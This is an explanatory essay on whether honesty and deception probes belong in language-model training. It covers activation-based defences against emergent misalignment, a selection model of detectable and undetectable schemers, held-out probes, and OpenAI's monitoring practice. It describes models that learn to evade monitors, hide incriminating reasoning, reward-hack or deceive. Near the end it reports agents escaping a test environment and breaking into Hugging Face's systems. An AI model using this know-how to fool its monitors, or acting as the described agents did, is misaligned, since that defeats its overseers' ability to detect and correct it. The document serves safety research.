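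That result is encouraging, but it has a simpler explanation than honesty. The researchers computed the loss by comparing the blue agent's activations when the red agent was out of sight with its activations when the red agent was in view. Making these activations alike teaches the network to ignore whether the red agent is nearby, and an agent that ignores its target can't lure it. A language model needs to keep track of its user to be helpful, so it could not become honest in this way without becoming much less useful.

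Carauleanu and colleagues mainly checked behaviour, which the loss did not score directly. They also found that overlap alone could distinguish the original deceptive agent from an honest one with perfect accuracy over 500 or more episodes. However, overlap can no longer serve as an independent check once training raises it directly. They acknowledge that a model might respond by deceiving itself, although they expect false beliefs to hurt its performance. They had not yet tried the method on models that conceal their aims over long periods.

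### Removing a direction while the model learns

The other methods mostly target emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. In the best-known case, a model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code began to praise dictators and recommend crimes. Such training can also make a model less honest. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice lowered its honesty score on MASK from 56.3% to 46.2%. A method that prevents emergent misalignment might therefore also prevent some dishonesty, though that is a smaller claim than saying it can make a dishonest model honest.

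Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes unwanted directions from the activations by ablation while the model learns a task. This also changes the gradient. If v is a removed direction of length 1 and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the ablated activation, the gradient that reaches the original activation is

g − (v · g)v.

With v = (1, 0) and a gradient g = (3, 4), the earlier layers receive (0, 4), so they get no signal to strengthen or weaken v. The later layers can't learn to rely on v because it is missing from their inputs. A probe penalty does nearly the opposite, since the gradient it adds lies entirely along the probe's direction. CAFT doesn't reward the model for hiding v, although the model may still learn the same behavior through other directions.

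*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that CAFT reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold on two models with 24 and 32 billion parameters. For each model, CAFT requires a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many separate features, and people have to interpret those features before choosing which to remove. Nanda, a co-author of the CAFT paper, writes more cautiously in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that the approach "seems to somewhat work".

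*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tests a similar intervention on a model with 14 billion parameters. Nadaf had the model read identical replies under two prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as carefully cautious. The differences in activations gave a small set of directions for this contrast. Nadaf fixed these directions before fine-tuning the model on bad advice, then removed them from its activations throughout the fine-tuning.

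Removing the chosen directions cut broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%, although those may have carried less of the model's normal activity than the chosen ones. Adding the chosen directions to the original model made as many as 45.4% of its answers misaligned, which is good evidence that they affect behaviour. Few honesty probes have passed a comparable test.

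Removing the directions from a model that had already become misaligned eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. Three attempts to edit the weights after training also failed, and in one, nearly all of the removed structure formed again. This favours intervening during training, as RR does, over repairing the model later.

However, the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give, and its score for doing so fell from 0.902 to 0.000. This could be an advantage in honesty training, since a developer wouldn't want the model to learn to lie even if raters rewarded lies. But Nadaf warns that the score comes from the same alignment ratings as the main result, so it would fall whenever the model became better behaved in general. Nadaf also didn't test whether this model could still portray a bad character. A different intervention, which restricted the weight changes, badly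 damaged that ability, and a similar loss in honesty training could leave a model unable to write a convincing swindler.

### Adding the unwanted trait during training

Preventive steering, which researchers at Anthropic proposed in 2025, adds an "evil" direction to a model's activations while the model trains on bad examples. The direction is a persona vector, the difference between the model's average activations when it answers under an "evil" prompt and under a helpful one.

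Suppose a model's activations start at 0 along the evil direction, and the model reproduces some bad advice best when they are at 2. Ordinary training moves them to 2. If the developer adds a vector during training that shifts them by 2 units, they are already at 2, so training doesn't need to change the weights to move them there. When the developer stops adding the vector, the activations return to 0.

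The same reasoning predicts that subtracting the evil direction would backfire. If training subtracts 2 units, the weights would have to learn to produce 4, so once the subtraction stopped, the model would be worse than after ordinary training. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering away from a persona direction during training raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. They ran it only once per condition, on a 7-billion-parameter model, but it suggests a problem with the obvious way to train with an honesty direction. Pushing a model towards honesty while it learns from dishonest examples could make it less honest afterwards.

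In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) compared preventive steering with several other defences. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on four sets of bad examples, with one run for each setting. The table shows how often the model gave misaligned answers to general questions and how often it produced the bad answers it was trained on.

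| Training data | General questions, ordinary training | General questions, preventive steering | Trained task, ordinary training | Trained task, preventive steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 0.1% | 51.6% | 51.3% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% | 1.0% | 22.7% | 3.9% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% | 0.2% | 51.7% | 29.7% |
| Security advice | 26.3% | 1.8% | 16.8% | 6.2% |

Preventive steering cut emergent misalignment by an average of 96.6%. On three of the four data sets, it also made the model much worse at learning the bad task. On the fourth, insecure code, the model learned the task fully and its bad behaviour didn't spread. Perhaps writing insecure code depends less on a general evil persona than giving dangerous advice does.

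On harmless tasks, preventive steering did no damage in supervised training, where the model learns from fixed answers, but it failed in RL. Ordinary RL raised a small model's accuracy on school mathematics from 66% to 91%. With the evil vector added during training, accuracy stayed at 66% at a strength of 1 and fell to 38% at a strength of 5. In RL the model learns from answers it writes itself, and the vector probably makes those answers worse. This seriously limits the method's use for honesty training, since much of the concern is about models that learn in RL to deceive their raters.

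A method that doesn't intervene on the activations did almost as well. Kaczér and colleagues mixed a small amount of well-behaved conversation into the bad data, choosing examples to which a misaligned model assigned much lower probability than an aligned one did. Adding 5% of such data reduced emergent misalignment by 94.3%, and the model could still learn the narrow task. They recommend this method over preventive steering, even though it produced more incoherent answers. Anyone who proposes honesty training through activations should show that it does better than adding honest examples.

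They measured emergent misalignment with eight open-ended questions in three formats each, and a language model graded the answers. That may not be enough to show the behaviour is gone. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that after common remedies, a model can pass general tests but still misbehave when the context contains certain triggers. The paper did not test preventive steering, which developers don't commonly use in production. But a model that lies only when it has something to hide would pass the same sort of general test.

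Kaczér and colleagues used a direction for evil and did not try one for deception. Doing so would require a direction that makes the model lie when added, and a direction that works as an accurate probe may not do that. Tests of misaligned answers also would not measure whether the trained model still represented its lies in a way a probe could read.

### Selecting what the model learns

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* gives a general reason why such methods might work. It names CAFT and preventive steering among the company's inspirations. Its main principle is "not to fight against gradient descent". If the data require the model to learn a concept, blocking one way of learning it will eventually fail because the model will learn it another way. Intentional design instead selects which of the things each example would teach are learned.

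Goodfire gives the example of a text that solves a mathematics problem in pirate speech. Training on many such texts improves the model's mathematics and makes it talk like a pirate. To separate these effects, Goodfire takes the dot product of each feature's direction with the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations, weights it by how active the feature is, and averages over the text. A large value suggests that training on the text would change that feature. People or another model can then use the features' labels to choose what the trained model should learn, in this case the mathematics but not the pirate speech.

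The essay says that algorithms for making this selection exist but does not describe one in detail. It rules out the simplest method, removing the pirate directions from the gradient. Nadaf's results are consistent with this. Removing the reckless directions from the gradients of the weights that write to the activations left misalignment at 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without a filter. Removing them from the activations had prevented misalignment completely. The gradient experiments also trained fewer kinds of weights, which may explain part of the difference between the two methods.

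Penalising the right features does work for a while. In Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, the penalty applies to features that passed a demanding test. Adding a feature's direction to a normal model had to make it misbehave, and steering a misaligned model the other way had to improve it. The loss then penalises a harmful feature k only when training raises its activation z_k above the original model's level:

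ReLU(z_k − z_k,orig)².

A matching term covers features whose decrease causes misbehaviour. Averaged over six kinds of bad training data, the method reduced emergent misalignment by 93% and performance on the trained task by about 4%. But when training went on for much longer, misalignment returned. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found signs that other features or layers had taken over the role of the blocked features.

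This is the best evidence for the critics' objection that intentional design still optimises against an interpretability tool. The tool identifies only some of what an example teaches, and anything it misses or mislabels still gets into the model. Even if a developer removes every recognised form of deception from the training signal, the model could still learn the unrecognised forms. A commenter under Nanda's post expects developers to adopt any useful method of this kind until someone proves that it causes obfuscation, which puts the burden of proof on the wrong side.

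Goodfire replies that simple versions of training against a probe fail, but that modified versions have survived heavy training in its own experiments. Its main published example is the hallucination work, in which the reward probes read a frozen copy of the model. It also mentions changes to how gradients flow, which it says training has "not routed around in our experiments so far". Outsiders will find this claim hard to assess without the methods and results. The company suggests training with one set of interpretability tools and testing with another, to keep an independent check.

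Goodfire's principle also implies a limit on what selection could do for honesty. If a company trains its shop assistant with a reward for each heater sold, and customers buy more heaters when they don't hear about a fault, then not mentioning the fault helps earn the reward. Removing a direction for deception would therefore oppose the gradient, which Goodfire says eventually fails.

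## Should some probes be kept out of training?

After honesty training, a developer has to find out whether the model has become honest. The probes used in training are poor tests of this, because the model was trained to lower their scores. Machine-learning researchers face the same problem with data. A model can do well on its training examples by memorising them, so researchers test it on examples kept out of training. Held-out probes extend this rule to interpretability, and Cundy and Gleave's advice to keep separate monitors out of training is one version of this approach.

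### Why a probe loses its value as evidence

Call a probe silent if it raises no flag. The evidence that silence provides for honesty depends on the ratio

P(silent | honest) / P(silent | deceptive).

If a probe has a false positive rate of 1% and misses 10% of deception, it is silent in 99% of honest cases and 10% of deceptive ones, so silence multiplies the odds of honesty by 0.99/0.10, or 9.9. Training against the probe can raise the share of deception it misses. If that share reaches 99%, the multiplier falls to 1 and silence is no evidence of honesty. The developer can't tell from this probe how far the multiplier has fallen, since the probe is silent either way.

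A commenter on Nanda's post *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* argues that keeping some probes out of training matters more when developers train on activations than when they train on behaviour. A developer who trains on behaviour can still check the model's chain of thought, which comes earlier in the process. If the chain of thought was also trained on, the developer can still check the activations. After training on activations, there may be nothing earlier to check.

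A 2025 experiment shows how much can depend on a signal of this kind. In OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, researchers taught two models to read and reason about a written rule against scheming before acting. Scheming means pretending to share the developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. The rate of covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task, fell from 13% to 0.4% in one model and from 8.7% to 0.3% in the other.

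The models may have improved, or they may have become better at recognising tests. OpenAI acknowledges this and says its results rely on being able to read and trust the models' reasoning. If training had also rewarded the reasoning for looking innocent, researchers could not have used it to choose between the two explanations.

### What training against a monitor selects for

*When should we train against a scheming monitor?* offers a simple model of the decision. It treats the training process as a draw from the models that the process might produce. Without training against the monitor, the result is

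- an aligned model with probability A,
- a schemer that the monitor detects at least some of the time, with probability W, or
- a schemer that evades the monitor, with probability S.

These add up to 1. Suppose training against the monitor eliminates every detectable schemer and has no other effect. The other two probabilities keep their proportions, and dividing each by their sum makes them add up to 1 again. The chance of an undetectable schemer is then

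S / (A + S).

With the invented values A = 0.6, W = 0.3 and S = 0.1, the chance of an undetectable schemer rises from 0.1 to 0.1/0.7, or about 0.143. The chance of an aligned model also rises, from 0.6 to about 0.857, because training divides the 0.3 between the two.

Training may also favour one of the remaining outcomes. Let R be the factor by which it multiplies the ratio A/S. If the monitor is hard to game, R may be above 1, and if scheming is an easy way to satisfy it, R may be below 1. The chance of an undetectable schemer becomes

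S / (RA + S).

This is no higher than S when RA + S is at least 1. Since 1 equals A + W + S, the condition is RA ≥ A + W, which simplifies to

R ≥ 1 + W/A.

With the values above, R must be at least 1.5.

| | Aligned | Detectable schemer | Undetectable schemer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training against the monitor | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Training with R = 0.5 | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| Training with R = 1 | 85.7% | 0% | 14.3% |
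| Training with R = 1.5 | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Training with R = 3 | 94.7% | 0% | 5.3% |

At R = 1.5, the whole 30% goes to aligned models. This is demanding because every model that would have been a detectable schemer has to turn out aligned, unless training also makes some undetectable schemers aligned.

The post works through a case with more scheming, in which a developer runs a monitor on several unsuccessful release candidates and finds that about 60% are detectable schemers. If the developer assumes that undetectable schemers make up less than 10%, A is at least 0.3, and an R of 3 is enough. The post recommends against training in this case because there is little evidence that training would generalise that well.

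Developers should therefore be more cautious when the monitor finds more scheming, because additional examples contain more information about which failures the monitor detects, as well as about what training should remove. The post adds that many examples from a single version of the model are less worrying than examples from many versions, because W is the share of possible models that scheme detectably.

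### Whether to minimise undetectable scheming

The threshold comes from comparing the chance of an undetectable schemer before and after training. Other comparisons favour training more. At R = 1, for example, the total chance of any kind of schemer falls from 40% to 14.3%. According to the post, training can still make sense below the threshold if a developer is about to hand over so much to the model that even a detectable schemer would be catastrophic, or if strong controls limit what a schemer could do.

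A developer might keep a probe out of training even above the threshold. Detectable schemers can demonstrate the danger, and their frequency may help researchers estimate how common undetectable ones are.

The comparison also changes if a developer discards every model that the monitor flags and starts again. A commenter on the post notes that this is equivalent to the perfect filter in the first formula if the runs are independent. The developer then ends up with an undetectable schemer 14.3% of the time, the same as with training at R = 1. Compared with discarding flagged models, training lowers the risk whenever R is above 1. The stricter threshold of 1.5 applies to a developer who would otherwise stop after finding a schemer, or keep it under guard.

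Two runs on the same data will probably give similar results, so a developer who starts again will want to change something first. The post calls this the ideal first step, and its model covers only cases where the developer has already tried it or has run out of time.

### Objections to the selection model

The model depends on R, which nobody knows how to measure. The post suggests building many monitors whose errors seem uncorrelated, training against some and evaluating with the others. A commenter replies that researchers don't have enough such monitors to estimate R at present. The commenter also worries that developers benefit from claiming that training worked, and that outsiders find the claim harder to disprove once training has made the most obvious measuring device useless. The commenter would therefore keep monitors as far from training as possible by default.

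Another objection, raised by a commenter, is that researchers cannot deliberately build an undetectable schemer to practise on, because if they can tell that it is scheming, it belongs to W by definition. The commenter adds that the border between the two groups is probably fuzzy and depends on effort and luck, so researchers would have to work in the fuzzy region and gradually push the border back.

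A fuzzy border also casts doubt on the assumption that training simply eliminates detectable schemers. One commenter argues that an undetectable schemer would not appear all at once, and that a model would have to pass through a detectable stage first. Training against the monitor could then push it into the undetectable stage. Let f be the share of detectable schemers that training turns into undetectable ones, with the rest becoming aligned. The chance of an undetectable schemer is then

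S + fW.

With the earlier values and f = 0.5, the risk is 25%. The ratio of aligned models to undetectable schemers falls from 6 to 3, so R is 0.5. Any f above zero raises the risk unless training also reaches the models that the monitor already misses.

A reply in the thread defends using probes in training for some kinds of failure. If a model often does something that causes little harm each time, such as deliberately underperforming on tests, a developer gains little by watching it happen repeatedly. Removing the behaviour may also make the model more useful for safety research. This exception is reasonable when the failure has other visible signs, because the developer can then check the result without the probe.

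The post concedes that its framework replaces one judgement call, whether to train, with another, how well the training will generalise. The change is still useful because it makes clear that a developer would need evidence of generalisation. A model can't provide that evidence just by no longer triggering the monitor it was trained against.

### Held-out probes must fail independently

A held-out probe can provide some of the missing evidence, but its value depends on which lies it misses. In an example with invented numbers, a developer has trained a model against one probe and thinks there is a 20% chance that the model still deceives people. The developer then runs a held-out probe that gives one verdict on the whole model and has a false positive rate of 1%.

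If the held-out probe misses 10% of deception, the chance that a model still deceives people when the probe is silent is

0.20 × 0.10 / (0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.99) = 2.5%.

If it misses 70%, the same calculation gives 15%, so a silent probe has barely reassured the developer.

A held-out probe that seems accurate can still have a higher miss rate on the deception that survives training. Suppose a model could deceive people in 1,000 ways, all equally likely at first, and the training probe and the held-out probe each catch 900 of them. Training removes the 900 that the training probe catches and leaves 100. If the probes fail independently, the held-out probe misses about 10 of those 100. But if the probes tend to miss the same ones, it might miss 70 of the 100 and only 30 of the other 900. Its TPR on the original 1,000 is 90% in both cases.

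A developer should therefore test the held-out probe on lies that the training probe misses. This takes a lot of data, since a training probe with a TPR of 90% misses only 100 of every 1,000 lies. The test also covers only the kinds of lie that the developer has collected.

A second held-out probe helps only if it catches deception that the first misses. If it misses 10% of deception independently of the first, and neither probe flags anything, the chance of deception falls from 2.5% to about 0.25%. If the two probes always agree, the chance stays at 2.5%.

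Shared blind spots do less damage when the held-out probe flags deception than when it doesn't. Even if the probe misses 70% of deception, a flag raises the chance of deception from 20% to 88%, compared with 96% if it misses only 10%. A mediocre held-out probe can therefore give a useful warning, but the absence of a flag doesn't justify much confidence that there is no deception.

### How a held-out probe leaks into training

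A probe can still affect training even if it is kept out of the loss and the reward. Developers try many versions of a model, with different data, rewards or settings, and choose the ones that do best on tests. If a held-out probe is one of those tests, developers will tend to choose versions that score well on it.

The selection model also applies to training recipes. Suppose a developer tries 100 recipes. Ten produce honest models, 85 produce models whose deception the held-out probe catches, and five produce models whose deception it misses. A recipe picked at random leads to undetected deception 5% of the time. If the developer picks only from the 15 recipes that pass the probe, this rises to a third. The probe is still useful, because it raises the share of honest models among the candidates from a tenth to two thirds. But the developer has already used the probe's result to choose the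 recipe, so the same result can't also be independent confirmation that the chosen model is honest.

A smaller problem is that noise can make the selected model look more honest than it is. Suppose 20 versions of a model all deceive at the same rate, and a held-out probe would flag 10% of each version's answers in the long run. The developer runs the probe on 100 answers from each version and keeps the version with the fewest flags. On average, that version will have about 5% of its answers flagged, although it is no more honest than the others. Testing it on new answers removes this error, but doesn't help if the developer has selected a model whose lies the probe misses.

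Choosing between models with a held-out probe leaks information about the probe much more slowly than training against it does. A choice among 16 models can reveal at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits about the probe, and ten such choices at most 40. An RL run in which a probe flags or passes 100,000 answers can reveal up to 100,000 bits. Forty bits are enough to select a model whose deception the probe misses, if the candidates already include one, but far too few to teach a model the details of a complicated probe.

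How a developer responds to a warning also matters. A commenter on *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* describes a cautious procedure for dealing with reward hacking:

1. Monitor the internal signs of reward hacking during RL, without adding them to the reward.
2. When they increase, stop and find the tasks on which the model has suddenly started to succeed.
3. Fix the flaws that it exploited, in those tasks and in any others that share them.
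4. Return to a version of the model from before the hacking began, and continue training on the repaired tasks.

Training never rewards the model for hiding anything from the detector. The commenter accepts that a model might still learn by chance to cheat without being detected. Repeating the procedure many times makes this more likely. But the repairs remove the reason to cheat, which seems safer than penalising the cheating that the detector finds.

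A second commenter argues that every held-out technique eventually loses its value as a test, because developers keep acting on its results and models come to behave as though they had been trained on it directly. Once that value is close to zero, the commenter would train against the technique. This would make sense if the developer had newer probes ready to replace it. Otherwise, the developer would be giving up its last check.

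### What separation would require

The most important difference between held-out probes and those used in training is probably the data they learn from. Natarajan and colleagues found that the wording of the prompts used to fit a probe mattered far more than the choice of factual statements, so two probes fitted with the same pair of prompts may make the same mistakes, such as treating obedience as honesty. Drawing new random samples from the same data set doesn't fix this. A held-out probe should learn from different kinds of lies, with different incidental features.

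Holding out a probe that reads a different layer offers less protection than holding out a different method, because a change that hides deception at layer 10 may also affect the activations a probe reads at layer 20. If the training probe is linear, the held-out check could be a nonlinear probe, or something that doesn't read activations at all, such as comparing a model's claims about its work with a log of that work.

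Having a separate team run the held-out probes can limit leakage. If the training team sees a held-out probe's score on every answer, it will be tempted to adjust the training data until the scores improve, perhaps without meaning to. The team running the probe could report only whether the model passed, and could agree in advance how many times it will run the test. A model that fails is then harder to repair, because the training team learns little about why it failed. A developer could resolve this by using some of the held-out probes to diagnose problems and reserving the rest for a single final test.

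### Replies to the test-set argument

Nanda calls the rule against training on internals an "isolated demand for rigor", meaning that critics hold such training to a standard they don't apply to training on behaviour. The reply that a developer must keep some earlier signal untouched partly answers this objection, because it gives a reason to treat internals differently, but it doesn't justify leaving every internal signal untouched. If probes for different concepts fail independently, a developer could train on some and test with others.

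Nanda also doubts that probes are ready to serve as a test set. He writes that "We don't have lie detectors that I trust", and that researchers haven't yet shown internals to be important for anything except catching misuse. The evidence on unprompted lies supports him. Hollinsworth and colleagues' detector caught only 9% of one model's unprompted lies. If a held-out probe caught the same share of deception, again with an FPR of 1%, a negative result would lower a 20% chance of deception only to 18.7%, so a developer would lose almost nothing by using that probe in training instead.

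But a probe that misses 91% of lies also makes a poor training signal, as the arithmetic on SOLiD's rewards showed. Nanda's doubt therefore weakens the case for protecting current probes but does little to strengthen the case for training against them. The doubt would favour training more strongly if some probes made good training signals but bad tests. This is conceivable, because a training signal can work if it makes honesty slightly easier than deception in most cases, while a test has to catch the exceptions.

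Nanda suggests that the purpose of training matters too. For example, he expects training against a probe for clumsy code to damage audits much less than training against a probe for bad intentions. Preventing reward hacking falls somewhere in between, because it improves a model's work but might also make deception harder to detect.

Byrnes's defence of systems that keep beliefs and desires apart also has a gap, which he acknowledged in a February 2026 correction to *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*. Suppose a system's beliefs already include two plans for deception, one that sets off the detector and one that doesn't. The reward would not directly create the second plan. But if the system tried that plan by chance, the reward would make it more likely to try it again, and partly successful versions could lead it to the full plan step by step.

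Byrnes thinks that something similar happens in people. Someone who finds the reaction to eye contact overwhelming may learn to avoid triggering it while still accurately understanding how others feel. So even a system with separate beliefs and desires would need a check that training had not used.

A commenter on Byrnes's post proposes building the missing separation into language models through gradient routing, which limits particular updates to chosen parts of a network. Updates from a detector's reward would change only the weights responsible for desires. The commenter admits that current models may not have such weights, and that nobody knows how to create them without making the model less capable.

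The most ambitious reply is that alignment will require training on a model's internals, so keeping probes out of training would leave the main problem unsolved. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* argues that current methods reward good answers however the model produced them. A sufficiently capable model with bad aims could give the same answers as a good one. No one yet knows how to edit the bad aims out by hand, so developers would have to use detectors to guide training.

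If outputs can't distinguish two models and training uses only outputs, nothing in the training favours the honest one. This is a serious argument against a total ban on using probes in training. But the same limitation makes independent checks more necessary, because a model that had learned to satisfy the detector would also give good answers. The post's author would apply the method near the start of training, when the model is less capable and good aims might form and last. This fits well with holding out other probes until the end.

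### What developers do now

OpenAI's clearest rule of this kind concerns written reasoning. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier RL run continues. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines say that automated graders, the models that score answers for the reward, should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. Graders may penalise a model for exploiting a flaw in its task, but they have to judge its actions, which leaves the reasoning available as a check.

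The rule is easy to break by accident. OpenAI had a policy against grading chains of thought, but a new automated system detected that graders had seen them in some RL runs. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, OpenAI's account of the problem, lists several released models among those affected, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. The company found no clear loss of monitorability (how reliably monitors can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions), but it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

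*A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by Redwood Research, an organisation that studies how to use untrusted AI systems safely, mostly agrees with the original analysis. The accidental grading suggests that a little unintended pressure need not ruin a signal. It also shows that a policy without technical enforcement may fail unnoticed across several models.

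A signal can weaken even if developers keep it out of training. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit alignment beyond reading the chain of thought, which is an argument for better probes.

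The overview also reports that, in a simulation of over 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. OpenAI counts this as an improvement in alignment, and other tests support that. But if those flags depended partly on written reasoning, some of the drop could come from weaker detection.

Design changes could make written reasoning even less informative. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which run activations through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation without producing any text. Several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further. By December, OpenAI was proposing shared safety standards for the industry. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants the criteria for passing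 the first capability threshold to focus on monitorability, because it has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable.

OpenAI also uses probes on activations, mainly to detect dangerous actions rather than lies. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that read the activations at every token a model generates and pass possible problems to automated investigators. The system checks for unauthorised access, stolen data, destructive behaviour and attempts to get around safeguards. The whole monitoring system adds an estimated 20% to the computation it covers.

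Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes these probes as the first of several layers, followed by models that review the reasoning and actions. OpenAI replayed the record of the July incident in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the replay, the new system alerted staff about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment, more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face. The replay tested the layers together, so it doesn't show how much the probes contributed.

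The probes run during RL, but OpenAI describes them as triggers for alerts and investigations, not as part of the reward. That makes them the kind of monitor the test-set argument requires, although staff responses to alerts may still influence training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company evaluates monitorability both during training and before deployment, so it at least checks for the loss that critics fear.

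Anthropic has also started to discuss interpretability in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. In early 2026, Nanda called this very recent and judged the uses "experimental and non-load-bearing", meaning that the safety conclusions did not depend on them. By that assessment, Anthropic was not yet using model internals as a decisive held-out test.

Outside assessors could provide the separation between teams. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including Apollo Research and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice but says the arrangement falls short of chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo will examine whether training encouraged models to work against their developers and whether the reasoning behind such behaviour would be detectable.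 OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not ask for findings to be removed simply because they are unfavourable.

Goodfire will analyse the models' internals, and its main tasks include monitoring and debugging training runs, so its findings will probably influence later training. To provide a held-out test as well, Goodfire or another assessor would have to reserve some probes and withhold their results from the training team until the run ended.
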